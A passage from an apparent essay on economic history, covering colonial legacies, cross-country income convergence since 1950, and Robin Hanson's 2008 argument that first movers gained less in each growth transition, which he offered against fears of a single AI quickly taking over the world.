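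Europeans then settled in large numbers in the temperate regions, and they were spinning cotton by machine in the United States within 20 years of Cromford. Industry reached North America early, but few of the people who gained from it were descended from the people living there in 1492.

Louis Putterman and David Weil measured how much this distinction between places and people matters. In *Post-1500 Population Flows and the Long-Run Determinants of Economic Growth and Inequality* (2010), they estimated, for 165 countries, where the ancestors of today's population had lived in 1500. They then recalculated each country's early history as an average over those ancestors:

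adjusted history of country i = Σⱼ (share of i's people with ancestors from j) × (history of j)

The length of time a place had had organized states by 1500 explains about 6% of the variation in present income. The same measure for the ancestors of the people who live there now explains about 22%. For the length of time since farming began, the figures are about 8% for the place and 24% for the ancestors. Countries whose people have ancestors with very different histories of statehood or farming also tend to have more unequal incomes.

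These correlations do not show what the ancestors passed on, which could have been skills, forms of government or wealth, including land they had taken from others. They do change the meaning of another pattern: among former colonies, the places that were densely populated in 1500 tend to be poorer today. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson called this a "reversal of fortune." Areendam Chanda, Justin Cook and Putterman (2014) found that it disappears when one follows populations instead of places.

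### Forced labour in the Andes

Where enough local people survived, colonial governments could force them to work. From 1573 to 1812, Spain's labour draft, the *mita*, required more than 200 communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their men to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) compared districts on either side of the *mita*'s boundary.

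Her method, regression discontinuity, assumes the two sides of the boundary are alike in everything but the draft. Much of the boundary follows the steep edge of the Andes, where altitude and ethnic groups also change, so she used only a stretch in southern Peru where neither does. Tax and population records from just before 1573 show no differences between the two sides of that stretch. Today, households on the drafted side consume about 25% less, and children there are about 6 percentage points more likely to be stunted, in a region where 40% of children are.

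The result for children is more reliable because it rests on the heights of about 100,000 to 160,000 schoolchildren in most versions, while the consumption survey covered at most 71 districts. In the version that adjusts most flexibly for location, the estimated loss of consumption is about as large but no longer statistically significant. People also fled the draft, often to exempt districts. If the healthiest or most skilled were the most likely to leave, the differences between districts partly reflect who moved, not just how the draft affected people.

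Dell traces the lasting effect to land ownership. To keep workers available for the mines, Spain discouraged large estates in drafted districts and left the land in communal hands. After independence, Peru abolished communal ownership without giving peasants secure titles, and outsiders seized much of their land. Estate owners elsewhere had secure property and enough influence to get roads built. Small farmers there still use these roads to reach markets, while more people in the drafted districts are subsistence farmers. Large estates were better for later incomes than land without secure titles, though small farms with secure titles might have been better than either.

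### The slave trades

Between 1400 and 1900, slave traders took about 12 million people from Africa across the Atlantic and about 6 million across the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. Nunn (2008), in *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, estimated how many came from each present-day country. Shipping records show how many people left each stretch of coast, but many captives came from inland. Nunn therefore used sale records, plantation lists and court papers that named slaves' ethnic groups to estimate how many of the people shipped from each port came from each country. His samples give the origins of 80,656 people in the Atlantic trade but only 67 in the Red Sea trade.

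Countries that lost more people to the slave trade, relative to their size, are poorer today. An increase of one standard deviation in slave exports is associated with a decrease of 0.36 to 0.62 standard deviations in the logarithm of income in 2000. If this relationship is causal, a typical country would have had an income of $1,864 per head instead of $1,249 if its slave exports had been one standard deviation lower.

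Earlier poverty does not seem to explain why the regions that sold more slaves were poorer later, because the more densely populated parts of Africa, which were probably the more prosperous, tended to export more. There is also a plausible explanation of how the trade did damage. People needed weapons to protect themselves from raiders and could get them from Europeans in exchange for captives, so they became raiders too. Courts began to punish people with enslavement instead of fines and beatings. In 1526 the king of Kongo complained to Portugal that traders were seizing even his relatives, and his kingdom later collapsed.

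Nunn also used each country's distance from the main slave markets to predict its slave exports, since distance affected how many people traders took but was not a result of local poverty. The estimated effects were about twice as large, but distance predicts exports poorly. In one version with controls for geography, the 95% confidence interval has no limits. Distance from the Atlantic or the Sahara may also have affected other trade. Nunn later wrote in *Understanding the long-run effects of Africa's slave trades* that without the slave trades, 72% of the income gap between Africa and the rest of the world would not exist. That figure is far more precise than the evidence allows. The case for serious and lasting harm is good, but the size of that harm is very uncertain.

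### The Opium Wars and Perry's ships

China and Japan kept their own governments, but foreign powers used their fleets to set the rules for trade with them. British merchants paid for Chinese tea partly by selling Indian opium, which China had banned. In 1839 a Chinese official, Lin Zexu, destroyed more than 20,000 chests of it, and Britain went to war. The Treaty of Nanjing (1842) gave Britain Hong Kong and opened five ports, and a further agreement limited most import duties to about 5%. After a second war, from 1856 to 1860, China opened more ports and legalized the opium trade. Historians call these agreements unequal treaties because China gave concessions and received none in return.

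Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay with four American warships in 1853 and returned with a larger fleet the next year. Japan then agreed to supply American ships at two ports. Later treaties opened it to general trade from 1859 and exempted foreigners from its courts. From 1866, most of its import duties were limited to 5%, and Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911.

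Japan's direct gain from trading goods was probably modest. Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown (2005) valued Japan's later imports and exports at Japanese prices from before the opening. They calculated that trade could have raised Japan's income in the early 1850s by at most 8 or 9%. This estimate leaves out what Japan learned from foreigners, which probably brought much larger gains later.

In China, the effects were more local. Ruixue Jia, in *The Legacies of Forced Freedom* (2014), compared treaty ports with other prefectures on the coast or the Yangtze. The treaty ports grew faster before 1949, lost this advantage while China was largely closed to foreign trade, and grew faster again after the 1978 reforms. But foreign powers chose ports with good prospects, and some of the growth came from people moving there, so the gain to China as a whole must have been smaller.

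### Cheap yarn and the decline of Indian textiles

India faced the same British goods without a government of its own. Imports supplied less than 5% of its cotton cloth in the early 1830s and nearly 60% by about 1880. Amiya Bagchi compared an early survey of Bihar with the 1901 census and found that the share of people who depended on industry had fallen from 18.6% to 8.5%, though critics doubt that the survey counted spinners accurately. Paul Bairoch estimated that India's share of world manufacturing fell from about 25% in 1750 to under 3% in 1880, but much of that fall reflects growth elsewhere.

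Many Indian historians have blamed British policy. Britain charged duties of more than 60% on some Indian cloth in the 1810s, while British cloth entered India almost duty-free. In Bengal, the East India Company also used its political power to make weavers sell it cloth at low prices.

Costs, however, moved so far that policy alone cannot explain the decline. Edward Baines, in his history of the British cotton industry (1835), compared the cost of a pound of medium-quality yarn:

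| | English yarn | Indian yarn |
|---|---|---|
| 1812 | 2s 6d | 3s 7d |
| 1830 | 1s 2½d | 3s 7d |

By 1830 Indian yarn cost nearly three times as much as imported yarn. India would have needed a duty of almost 200%, less the cost of shipping, to make the prices equal. But many Indian weavers bought the cheap imported yarn and stayed in business, and handlooms still made about a quarter of India's cloth in the early twentieth century.

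David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson (2008) argue that the decline of India's textile industry began before machine-made cloth arrived. In their account, the break-up of the Mughal empire and a run of droughts raised grain prices in the later eighteenth century. Textile workers then needed higher wages, so Indian cloth lost some of its price advantage abroad. They attribute the decline from about 1810 to 1860 mainly to falling prices for British cloth.

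No one has convincingly shown how much of the decline was due to policy and how much to cost. Machines would probably have ended most hand spinning under any government, but policy had more influence over what replaced it. France and the United States protected their young cotton mills, and Juhász's French evidence suggests that even temporary protection could build a lasting industry. India could not choose to do this, and Britain removed the remaining Indian duties on British cotton goods in 1882. When India raised its cotton duties in the 1920s and 1930s, its own mills took much of the market from Lancashire.

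### Railways in India and sugar factories in Java

Colonial rulers also built things that their subjects could use. British India had no railways before 1853 and about 67,000 km of track by 1930. The government planned many lines to move troops, and for decades Indian taxpayers guaranteed British investors a return of about 5%.

Dave Donaldson studied how railways affected colonial India in *Railroads of the Raj* (2018). He used salt prices to measure the cost of transport. Each type of salt came from only one place, so the difference in its price between there and a distant district shows roughly what it cost to move. Railways reduced these differences and increased trade between districts. When a line reached a typical district, its farmers' real income rose by about 16%.

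To test whether the government had sent railways to districts that were about to prosper anyway, Donaldson looked at more than 40,000 km of lines that officials had planned but never built. He found no comparable rise in income along them, which makes his estimate one of the more convincing for any colonial investment. But the gain came mostly from farmers selling to wider markets, and it raised income once rather than starting steady growth. By Angus Maddison's figures, India's income per head grew by only about a quarter between 1870 and 1913, then fell slightly by 1950.

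Indian industry also gained less technical skill from the railways than it might have. By Fritz Lehmann's count, Indian workshops built about 700 locomotives before 1941, while the railways imported some 12,000 from Britain.

Java gained more industry from a harsher system. From 1830 the Dutch forced villages to grow cash crops for export, and at its peak this Cultivation System supplied about a third of the Dutch government's revenue. In *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy* (2020), Melissa Dell and Benjamin Olken studied the system's 94 sugar factories, which were central to it. Each factory needed a river for power, enough surrounding land for cane, and some distance from other factories. Dell and Olken used these requirements to identify other sites that would have been equally suitable, and compared them with the actual sites.

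People near the old factory sites are now less likely to farm and more likely to work in manufacturing. Their consumption is roughly 10 to 15% higher, and they have better roads and more schooling. Villages just inside the area that had to supply a factory also have more schools than those just outside it. Most of the factories closed long ago, but the transport links and related businesses around them survived. The comparison shows where in Java industry grew, but some of that industry might have grown elsewhere on the island if the factories had not been built. It also leaves out what villagers lost through forced labour and the famines of the 1840s.

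### Settler mortality and institutions

In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argued that colonies turned out so differently because Europeans could settle safely in some but not in others. In their account, Europeans who could settle safely set up courts and laws that protected property, including their own. Where disease killed too many settlers, Europeans set up governments designed to extract wealth with few of them present. Both kinds of institution outlasted colonial rule.

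A simple comparison of institutions and income cannot test this, because rich countries can afford better courts. The researchers needed an instrument, something that affects institutions but has no other connection with income today. They chose the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies, mostly from the nineteenth century. The calculation has two steps:

predicted institutions = a + b × ln(settler mortality)

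ln(income today) = c + d × (predicted institutions)

The second step uses only the differences in institutions that mortality predicts, so it leaves out differences that arose because a country was rich. Institutions are scored from 0 to 10 on how safe investors are from having their property seized. Across 64 former colonies, d was 0.94, so one extra point multiplies income by about 2.6. On this estimate, giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's would eventually make it about seven times richer.

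The method fails if settler mortality affects income in some other way. Malaria, for example, killed many of the settlers and still makes people ill, which could lower incomes directly. Acemoglu and his colleagues answered that adults born in these places had considerable immunity, and that their result held when they controlled for present-day malaria.

David Albouy (2012) questioned the mortality data. Only 28 of the 64 countries had their own death rates, and the other 36 were assigned rates from elsewhere, sometimes on mistaken evidence. The data also mixed rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, which were much higher. Once he allowed for these problems, mortality no longer reliably predicted institutions, and many of the confidence intervals for the effect of institutions on income became infinite.

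In their reply, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson said that Albouy had discarded almost 60% of their sample, including all of Latin America, and had classified campaigns inconsistently. They also capped the highest death rates at 250 per 1,000, which strengthened their result. The cap deals well with a few extreme figures but adds no information about countries that had no data. It's still reasonable to believe that Europeans avoided the deadliest places, but the multiplier of 2.6 is much less certain.

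Edward Glaeser and colleagues, in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), raised a different problem, which is that settlers brought their education as well as their laws. Settler mortality predicts a country's schooling at least as well as it predicts its institutions. When Glaeser and colleagues included both schooling and institutions in the calculation, only schooling mattered. They added that a score for safety from seizure partly reflects how rulers choose to behave, so a dictator who leaves investors alone scores well even if nothing restrains him.

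Acemoglu and Robinson, with Francisco Gallego, replied in 2014, using the presence of Protestant missionaries in the early twentieth century to predict schooling separately from institutions. They estimated that each extra year of schooling raised income by 6 to 10%, about what studies of individual workers find, and that institutions still had a large effect. But missionaries may have influenced more than schools, so this instrument has the same weakness as settler mortality. Settlers brought several things at once, and data from a few dozen countries probably cannot separate their effects. The local studies are better evidence that colonial rules had lasting effects, but they also show that extraction sometimes left useful factories behind.

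### Did force bring industry sooner?

Force sped up industrial growth most clearly in the United States, Canada and Australia, where settlers and their descendants received most of the benefit. In Asia, force had very different effects on the arrival of machinery and on wider industrial growth. The last column of this table uses Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke's estimates, which are rough but adequate for gaps this large.

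| Country | Conquest or forced opening begins | First mechanized cotton mill | Move out of farming begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1757 | 1817 | 1965 |
| China | 1842 | about 1890 | 1977 |
| Japan | 1854 | 1867 | 1874 |

India had its first mill 50 years before Japan, almost certainly because of its ties to Britain, but wider industrial growth came about 90 years later. Japan's treaties also kept its tariffs low, so low tariffs cannot fully explain India's delay. Japan could still decide how to spend its taxes, and it spent them on schools, engineers and model factories. The colonial government in India spent little on schooling and usually bought its equipment from Britain.

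Independence alone did not make a country industrialize. Siam, now Thailand, was never a colony, but it accepted a 3% limit on import duties in 1855, and its exports were mostly rice for the next century. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 but still had very little modern industry in 1950. British and Dutch colonies might have done no better than these two countries if they had stayed independent.

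Outside the settler colonies, force probably brought the first machines and railways sooner but delayed broad industrial growth, by decades in some places and hardly at all in others. Bénétrix, O'Rourke and Williamson found that rapid manufacturing growth spread after 1950, when many colonies were becoming independent, which is consistent with a delay. But the comparison with Japan probably exaggerates the delay, because countries with strong governments were better able to keep foreign rulers out and would also have been better placed to industrialize if no warships had come.

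## Catch-up growth and its failures since 1950

By the mid-1960s most colonies had become independent, and they could buy machines and hire engineers from any rich country. A few then grew faster than any country had before, but most failed to catch up for decades. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021) report in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* that income per head in the United States was 17 times India's in 1950 and nearly 30 times in 1990. By 2017 the ratio had fallen to 9.

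### Why a country behind the frontier can grow faster

Poor countries have little capital, such as machines, buildings and roads, and the first units of capital usually add the most. A village's first paved road helps its farmers more than its tenth. In 1956 the economist Robert Solow built a growth model on this idea. In a common version,

output per worker = A × k^(1/3)

where k is capital per worker and A is the quality of a country's methods. Suppose two countries use the same methods, but one has an eighth as much capital per worker. It produces half as much per worker, and each new machine there earns four times the return. People therefore have a strong reason to invest in the poorer country, and it should grow faster until it catches up.

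Scarce capital alone cannot explain the largest income gaps, however. If India had used American methods in 1950, this formula would give a 17-fold income gap only if Indian workers had nearly 5,000 times less capital than American workers. Investment in India would then have earned almost 300 times the American return, which investors would almost certainly have noticed. India must also have used less productive methods, so poor countries can catch up by copying better methods as well as by adding capital. Copying a method usually costs less than inventing it.

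Economists test for catching up with a regression that has one observation per country:

yearly growth of income per head = a + b × ln(income per head at the start) + error

A negative b means that poorer countries grew faster on average. Economists call this unconditional convergence when the regression includes no other explanatory variables. To test for conditional convergence, they add variables such as schooling, investment and government policy, and ask whether a poor country grows faster than a rich one that is similar in these respects. Conditional convergence can hold while poor countries fall further behind, if bad policies or poor schooling keep their long-run incomes low.

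When incomes converge at a steady rate, half the gap closes in

years = ln 2 / rate of convergence

At 2% a year, the rate that Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found among American states, halving the income gap takes about 35 years. At 0.7% a year it takes about 99. The gap is measured in logarithms, so halving it would raise a country from a sixteenth of the leader's income to a quarter, not to half.

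Robert Lucas used the advantage of copying to explain two centuries of growth in *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century* (2000). In his model every country has the same low income in 1800, when the leader begins to grow at 2% a year. Each of the others stagnates until it starts growing, at a random date, and from then on

growth rate = 2% + c × ln(leader's income / own income)

Each year the leader gets further ahead of countries that have not started growing, so those that start later grow faster at first. If c is 2%, for example, a country that starts in 1850, when the leader is 2.7 times as rich, initially grows at 4% a year. One that starts in 1950, when the leader is 20 times as rich, initially grows at 8%. Income differences between countries widen while most have not started growing, then shrink once most have. Lucas therefore expected them to shrink during the twenty-first century.

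The model fits the speed of the fastest late starters. British income per head took about 63 years to double in the mid-nineteenth century, while South Korea's doubled about every 11 years between 1960 and 1990. But the model's starting dates are random, so it does not explain why one country starts before another. Countries in the model also keep growing once they have started, whereas many real countries have stopped.

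### Rich countries converged while most poor ones fell behind

In an early test published in 1986, William Baumol compared 16 industrial countries from 1870 to 1979 and found that those with the lowest productivity at the start grew fastest. Starting productivity alone accounted for 88% of the variation in growth.

De Long, whose estimates of world output Hanson used, objected in 1988 that Baumol's sample almost guaranteed this result. The countries with good historical records were mostly those that had become rich. Countries that were poor in 1870, such as Japan, were in the sample only because they had grown quickly, while countries that had been fairly rich but then grew slowly, such as Argentina, were missing. When De Long instead chose countries by their 1870 income, which added seven and removed Japan, the estimated convergence fell by over 40%. Errors in the data could explain much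 of what remained, since understating a country's 1870 income makes it seem both poorer at the start and faster growing afterwards.

In *Divergence, Big Time* (1997), Lant Pritchett compared incomes across the whole world. Few records exist of poor countries' incomes in 1870, so he estimated how low they could have been. He reasoned that a population could not survive on an average much below $250 a year, at 1985 prices. American income per head was about $2,000 in 1870, so it was at most eight or nine times that of the poorest country. By 1990 the ratio was about 45. The argument is strong because the poorest countries could only have been richer than this in 1870, which would make the later divergence larger.

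In a 1993 study of whether countries were separating into groups, Danny Quah divided 118 countries into five bands by income relative to the world average and counted how often they changed bands between 1962 and 1985. In a typical year, 97% of countries in the lowest band and 99% in the highest stayed where they were, compared with 92 to 94% in the middle bands. If these rates continued, about half of all countries would end up in the top and bottom bands, leaving fewer in the middle. Each of these two groups would be a convergence club, a group whose incomes approach each other but not those of outsiders. This prediction is uncertain because small errors in the yearly rates have large effects over a century.

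Dani Rodrik found that manufacturing did converge. In *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (2013), he compared output per worker in the same industries across 118 countries. Industries that started further behind caught up at about 2.9% a year, enough to close half the gap in 24 years, even in countries with poor policies. But most workers in poor countries were not in manufacturing. If manufacturing makes up a tenth of an economy, growing three percentage points faster adds only 0.3 points to overall growth. Rodrik's data also mostly left out small informal workshops, which may not have caught up at all.

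### Did poor countries begin to catch up in the 1990s?

Two groups of economists reran the old regressions with about 25 more years of data and found that the sign of b had changed. The table gives the estimates from *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021). The table's last column compares two countries, one with half the income of the other.

| Ten years from | b | Standard error | Growth of the poorer country (points a year) |
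|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | +0.53 | 0.19 | 0.37 slower |
| 1970 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.05 faster |
| 1980 | +0.11 | 0.25 | 0.07 slower |
| 1990 | −0.13 | 0.22 | 0.09 faster |
| 2000 | −0.65 | 0.17 | 0.45 faster |
| 2007 | −0.76 | 0.15 | 0.53 faster |

Poor countries clearly fell behind rich ones in the 1960s and gained on them after 2000, but the estimates for the three decades between are too imprecise to show which way the gap moved. The estimates also depend on the exact starting year. Kremer and colleagues report divergence of 0.5% a year for 1985 to 1995, although the decades starting in 1980 and 1990 show almost no change.

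Patel and colleagues found the same reversal in three separate datasets, for periods starting after 1995. It happened partly because average growth fell by about half a percentage point in rich countries, while it rose by almost 1 point in low-income countries and about 1.5 points in middle-income ones. Another cause was that fewer poor countries suffered long declines. Income per head fell in 42% of low-income countries during the 1980s, but in only 16% during the 2010s. Middle-income countries grew fastest, which contradicts the popular idea that growth tends to stall once wages rise too high for cheap manufacturing.

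Catching up was nonetheless very slow. Patel and colleagues estimate that incomes converged at 0.425% a year from 2000 to 2019. At that rate, half the gap would take 163 years to close by the formula above, or 170 by theirs. Verma (2024), in *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century*, estimates a rate of 0.62% for all countries and 1.5% without sub-Saharan Africa. Even after two decades of catching up, the spread of incomes was wider than in 1980. In 1980, a country richer than 90% of the others had 19 times the income of one richer than only 10%. The ratio was 32 in 2000 and 25 in 2019.

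The poorest countries gained the least. *(In)stability in the Dynamics of the Cross-Country Distribution of Income Per Capita* (2025) finds that low-income countries made no progress relative to its sample's average between 1970 and 2019, so middle- and high-income countries must have produced most of the convergence after 2000. The low-income countries look like Quah's lower cluster, but the upper cluster has changed. Kremer and colleagues found that the richest 40% of countries converged strongly with each other from 1965 to 1995 but had stopped by the latest decade.

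*Growing Pains?*, a comment on their study, adds that inequality within countries rose over the same period, so convergence between countries helped poor people less than it seems. Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan, however, found that the income gap between the global North and South has grown by 170 to 270% since 1960, according to AlphaGalileo's press release *Global North-South income gap has widened dramatically*. An increase that large probably refers to the gap in dollars. If a poor country's income rises from $1,000 to $4,000 while a rich country's rises from $20,000 to $40,000, the ratio halves but the gap in dollars nearly doubles.

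### Capital, methods or better policies

Verma also used growth accounting to divide the change among capital, schooling and productivity. Between 1980 and 2000, poor countries outside sub-Saharan Africa were already gaining on rich ones in capital and schooling, but they fell behind in productivity, which fits Comin and Mestieri's finding that the gap in intensity of use widened. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. After 2000, productivity converged as well. It accounts for 46% of the narrowing of the gap between rich and poor countries outside sub-Saharan Africa, capital for 44% and schooling for 10%. Sub-Saharan Africa's poorest countries gained nearly as much in productivity but did not catch up in capital.

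Kremer and colleagues think better policies explain why poor countries began to catch up. Since 1985 poor countries have cut inflation and tariffs, and many have become more democratic. To test this explanation, the researchers added measures of investment, schooling, politics and finance to the regression. This changed b from +0.42 to −0.82 for 1985 to 1995, but only from −0.79 to −1.14 for 2005 to 2015. They conclude that poor countries were always catching up with rich ones that had similar policies, and that unconditional convergence appeared once policies became more alike.

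This is a reasonable account, but the evidence for its first half is weak. The standard error on −0.82 is 0.62, so the true figure could easily be zero, and the earlier regression covers 73 countries while the later one covers 113. Many policies that predicted growth after 1985 also no longer predicted it after 2005. For instance, countries with better scores for political rights grew much faster than others in the first period, but at about the same rate in the second. Perhaps policy matters less once the worst policies have gone. Economists may also have tried so many explanations in the 1990s that some fitted the data by chance.

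### The argument over country fixed effects

Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, argue that the trend towards convergence is a statistical artefact. Because the simple regression ignores lasting differences between countries, they gave each country its own constant (a fixed effect). With these constants, b was negative in every decade and showed no clear trend. When they estimated b separately for each country, it was negative in about 88% of them.

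The two regressions measure different things. A country whose income is normally a twentieth of America's might lose a tenth of that income in a drought and recover within a few years. A regression with fixed effects would record this as rapid convergence, because the country has returned to its own normal level, even though its income is still a twentieth of America's.

Kremer and colleagues accept the calculation but reply that fixed effects remove the differences they want to study. They first defended leaving out fixed effects by saying that these constants changed greatly from decade to decade, but withdrew the claim after Acemoglu and Molina showed that the constants were highly stable, with correlations above 95%. However, when Kremer and colleagues estimated the constants separately for each decade, they found that the constants had moved closer together since 1990, which is what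 catching up would look like in this kind of model.

*The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (Pesaran and Smith, 2026) is the latest challenge, based on data for 157 countries from 1950 to 2019. Pesaran and Smith allow countries to differ in how much they benefit from new technology, so each may have its own long-run growth rate as well as its own income level. On average, countries return to their own long-run paths at about 11% a year, roughly the pace of recovery from a recession. Simple regressions put convergence between countries at only 0.3 to 0.6% a year, which Pesaran and Smith regard as little evidence that countries are converging.

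That range includes the estimate by Patel and colleagues and comes close to the one by Kremer and colleagues, so much of the dispute is about how to interpret the number. The simple regression is the right way to test whether poor countries grew faster than rich ones, and after 2000 they did. But it is weak evidence about why they did, and Acemoglu and Molina are right that it cannot show that institutions have become less important.

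### Has catching up stopped?

Most of the studies that found convergence use data ending in 2019, and the figures since then are worse. The World Bank (2026) reported in January that about one in four developing economies had a lower income per head at the end of 2025 than in 2019, while nearly all advanced economies had a higher one. By June, according to Fortune (2026), the Bank had found that almost half of developing economies had failed to narrow the income gap with advanced economies since 2019. The World Bank (2026) also forecast that by 2028 developing economies other than China and India would together have gone nearly a decade without narrowing it.

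These figures are not directly comparable with the regressions, which count every country equally. The Bank's forecast adds economies together, which gives large ones more weight, and it leaves out two countries with over a third of the world's people. A column on the website Today in the Markets uses a method closer to that of the regressions. It reports that a country's income had almost no relationship with its growth between 2015 and 2022, and that poorer countries grew more slowly after 2019. The column is a weak source, but its results agree with the Bank's figures.

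Almost half of developing economies have therefore probably stopped catching up, as has the group as a whole if China and India are excluded. Nobody knows yet whether this is temporary. The pandemic and the energy crisis of 2026 would have slowed poor countries in any case, but if the column is right, the relationship had disappeared before either of them. Kremer and colleagues acknowledged that the convergence they found might be short-lived.

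### South Korea, China and Venezuela

The averages hide very different histories. The table uses Angus Maddison's last estimates of income per head, as a percentage of the American level.

| Country | 1950 | 1973 | 1990 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 9 | 17 | 38 | 63 |
| China | 5 | 5 | 8 | 22 |
| Venezuela | 78 | 64 | 36 | 34 |

South Korea was poor even before the war of 1950 to 1953, but most of its children were in primary school by 1960. Park Chung-hee, a general who seized power in 1961, took control of the banks and directed cheap loans to companies that met export targets. These companies licensed foreign designs and bought foreign machines. Exports rose from about 3% of output in 1960 to about 30% in 1980. The economy grew by about 10% a year between 1966 and 1990. The economist Alwyn Young calculated that productivity contributed less than 2 percentage points of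 this, and that capital, labour and schooling contributed the rest. But the new machines contained methods that others had invented, so his calculation probably understates how much growth came from copying.

China did not start catching up with the United States until after 1978, when its government began to let farming families sell crops for themselves and let foreign companies build factories in special zones. By the 2000s it was investing over 40% of its output. interest.co.nz, a financial news site, puts Chinese income per head at 29.2% of the American level in 2021 and 33.5% in 2026. These figures use newer price comparisons than Maddison's, so the two series are not exactly comparable. But they show that China was still catching up while almost half of developing economies were not.

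Oil made Venezuela one of the world's richer countries in 1950. Its governments borrowed heavily when oil prices were high in the 1970s and had to cut spending when prices fell in the 1980s. The country never developed other large export industries, and after 2013 its economy collapsed. Verma notes that its income per head is now below its 1960 level. In Lucas's model, a country that has entered the industrial age cannot drop back as Venezuela did.

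South Korea and China invested heavily, taught most of their people to read and moved millions of farm workers into factories that sold abroad. Rodrik's results suggest that this worked partly because countries catch up most reliably in manufacturing. India is a partial exception, because services contributed much more than factories to its growth after 1990.

Three countries chosen for their results are weak evidence about causes, and De Long's objection to Baumol applies here too. Many Latin American governments also directed loans to favoured industries, with much poorer results. Comparisons within Korea are more informative. North and South Korea shared a language and were both under Japanese colonial rule until 1945. The North began with more heavy industry, yet the South is now many times richer. Government evidently mattered a great deal, but the two systems differed in too many ways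 for this comparison to identify which policies were responsible. Nathan Lane studied a single policy, South Korea's support for heavy industry between 1973 and 1979, and found that the chosen industries grew faster than the others and kept their lead after the support ended. However, the government may have picked industries that already had good prospects, and his study does not show what the policy cost the rest of the economy.

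Luck probably played a part as well. Kremer and colleagues note that a country's growth in one decade is a poor predictor of its growth in the next. Policies and institutions usually change more slowly than growth rates do, so they cannot explain most of these swings.

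## Whether first movers gained less in each transition

South Korea began to industrialize more than a century after Britain, yet by 2008 its income per head was 63% of the American level. If latecomers can catch up that much, starting first may be worth less than it seems. In two posts on Overcoming Bias in June 2008, Hanson argued more broadly that the first groups to enter each new growth mode had gained less than the first groups to enter the one before. He was responding to the fear that one AI program in somebody's basement could become powerful enough within a few weeks to take over the world.

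### Hanson's argument

His first post, *History of Transition Inequality*, goes through the transitions in order. One small lineage of multicellular organisms came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. All living humans descend from a few thousand people at most, and later waves of migrants out of Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. Hanson thought farming had been less one-sided, because local people learned to farm fast enough to survive. He estimated that invading farmers contributed about 20–50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali.

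Industry seemed to have given its pioneers the smallest advantage. By Hanson's figures, Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500 and about 4% in 2008. He doubted that more than half of humanity descended from the Western Europeans of 1500, so he concluded that their descendants' share of the population had grown by a factor of less than 2.5, though half divided by 18% is about 2.8. He added that their gain in GDP was larger.

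The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity*, he offered three reasons why the gains might have shrunk:

- Each doubling time now contains fewer generations. If a lead lasts for a fixed number of doublings, which is an assumption, the leaders have fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else.
- People share knowledge more easily. When groups cannot learn from each other, a better method spreads only if the people who have it displace the rest.
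- Competitors depend on each other over larger areas. Hanson thought Britain had gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, because the region industrialized as a unit, while Western Europe had gained more relative to outsiders.

He called this an outside view, meaning a forecast based on similar past cases rather than the details of the present one. It led him to expect only moderate inequality from the next transition, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". That November, Hanson and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who took the basement scenario seriously, began a long debate on the subject.

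### Early farmers gained more than Hanson thought

Hanson wrote before geneticists could sequence prehistoric genomes in large numbers. They have since found that incoming farmers supplied 70–100% of the ancestry in most of Neolithic Europe, but much less in some other places, such as Tunisia and the Rhine–Meuse wetlands. Hanson's range is closer to some older estimates from the DNA of living Europeans. But living Europeans also descend from steppe herders who arrived after 3000 BC and reduced the farmers' share, so the size of the farmers' gain depends on when we measure it.

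Hanson's figures for farming and industry also aren't directly comparable, because the first is a final share and the second is a growth factor. But the farming share can be roughly converted into a growth factor. Anatolia has about 7% of the combined land area of Anatolia and Europe. If foragers once lived at the same density in both, and Anatolian farmers later supplied over 75% of the ancestry, their share grew at least tenfold, much more than the factor of 2.5 for industry.

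The new evidence therefore suggests a larger drop between farming and industry, at least in numbers of descendants. But it weakens the idea of a steady decline. Early farmers in Europe replaced most of the people around them, much as early humans had done, so almost all of the decline now falls between farming and industry.

The transitions before farming provide little evidence on this question. Hanson himself called attempts to identify and weigh the earliest transitions "very speculative" in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. A reader of his first post objected that multicellular organisms dominate only the small part of life that humans find interesting.

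### Measuring the gain from industry

Angus Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) puts Western Europe's share of the world's population at 13.1% in 1500 and 6.4% in 2001. Hanson's 18% is almost exactly the region's share of world output in 1500 (17.8%), so he may have used the wrong series. Growth from 13.1% to half of humanity would have been a 3.8-fold increase.

But that ceiling of half is probably far too high. Most of Western Europe's demographic gain came overseas, in what Maddison calls the Western Offshoots: the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their combined population grew about 30-fold between 1820 and 2001, while Western Europe's nearly tripled. The table below uses the offshoots to stand in for descendants abroad. It starts in 1700, Maddison's last date before mechanized industry. The ratios come from his unrounded figures, and the row on territory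 uses different dates and another source.

| Measure | Share in 1700 (%) | Share in 1913 (%) | Share in 2001 (%) | Change to 1913 | Change to 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population: Western Europe | 13.5 | 14.6 | 6.4 | ×1.1 | ×0.5 |
| World population: Western Europe and offshoots | 13.8 | 20.8 | 11.9 | ×1.5 | ×0.9 |
| World population: Britain | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | ×1.8 | ×0.7 |
| World output: Western Europe | 21.9 | 33.0 | 20.3 | ×1.5 | ×0.9 |
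| World output: Western Europe and offshoots | 22.1 | 54.4 | 44.9 | ×2.5 | ×2.0 |
| World output: Britain | 2.9 | 8.2 | 3.2 | ×2.9 | ×1.1 |
| Western European output: Britain | 13.2 | 24.9 | 15.9 | ×1.9 | ×1.2 |
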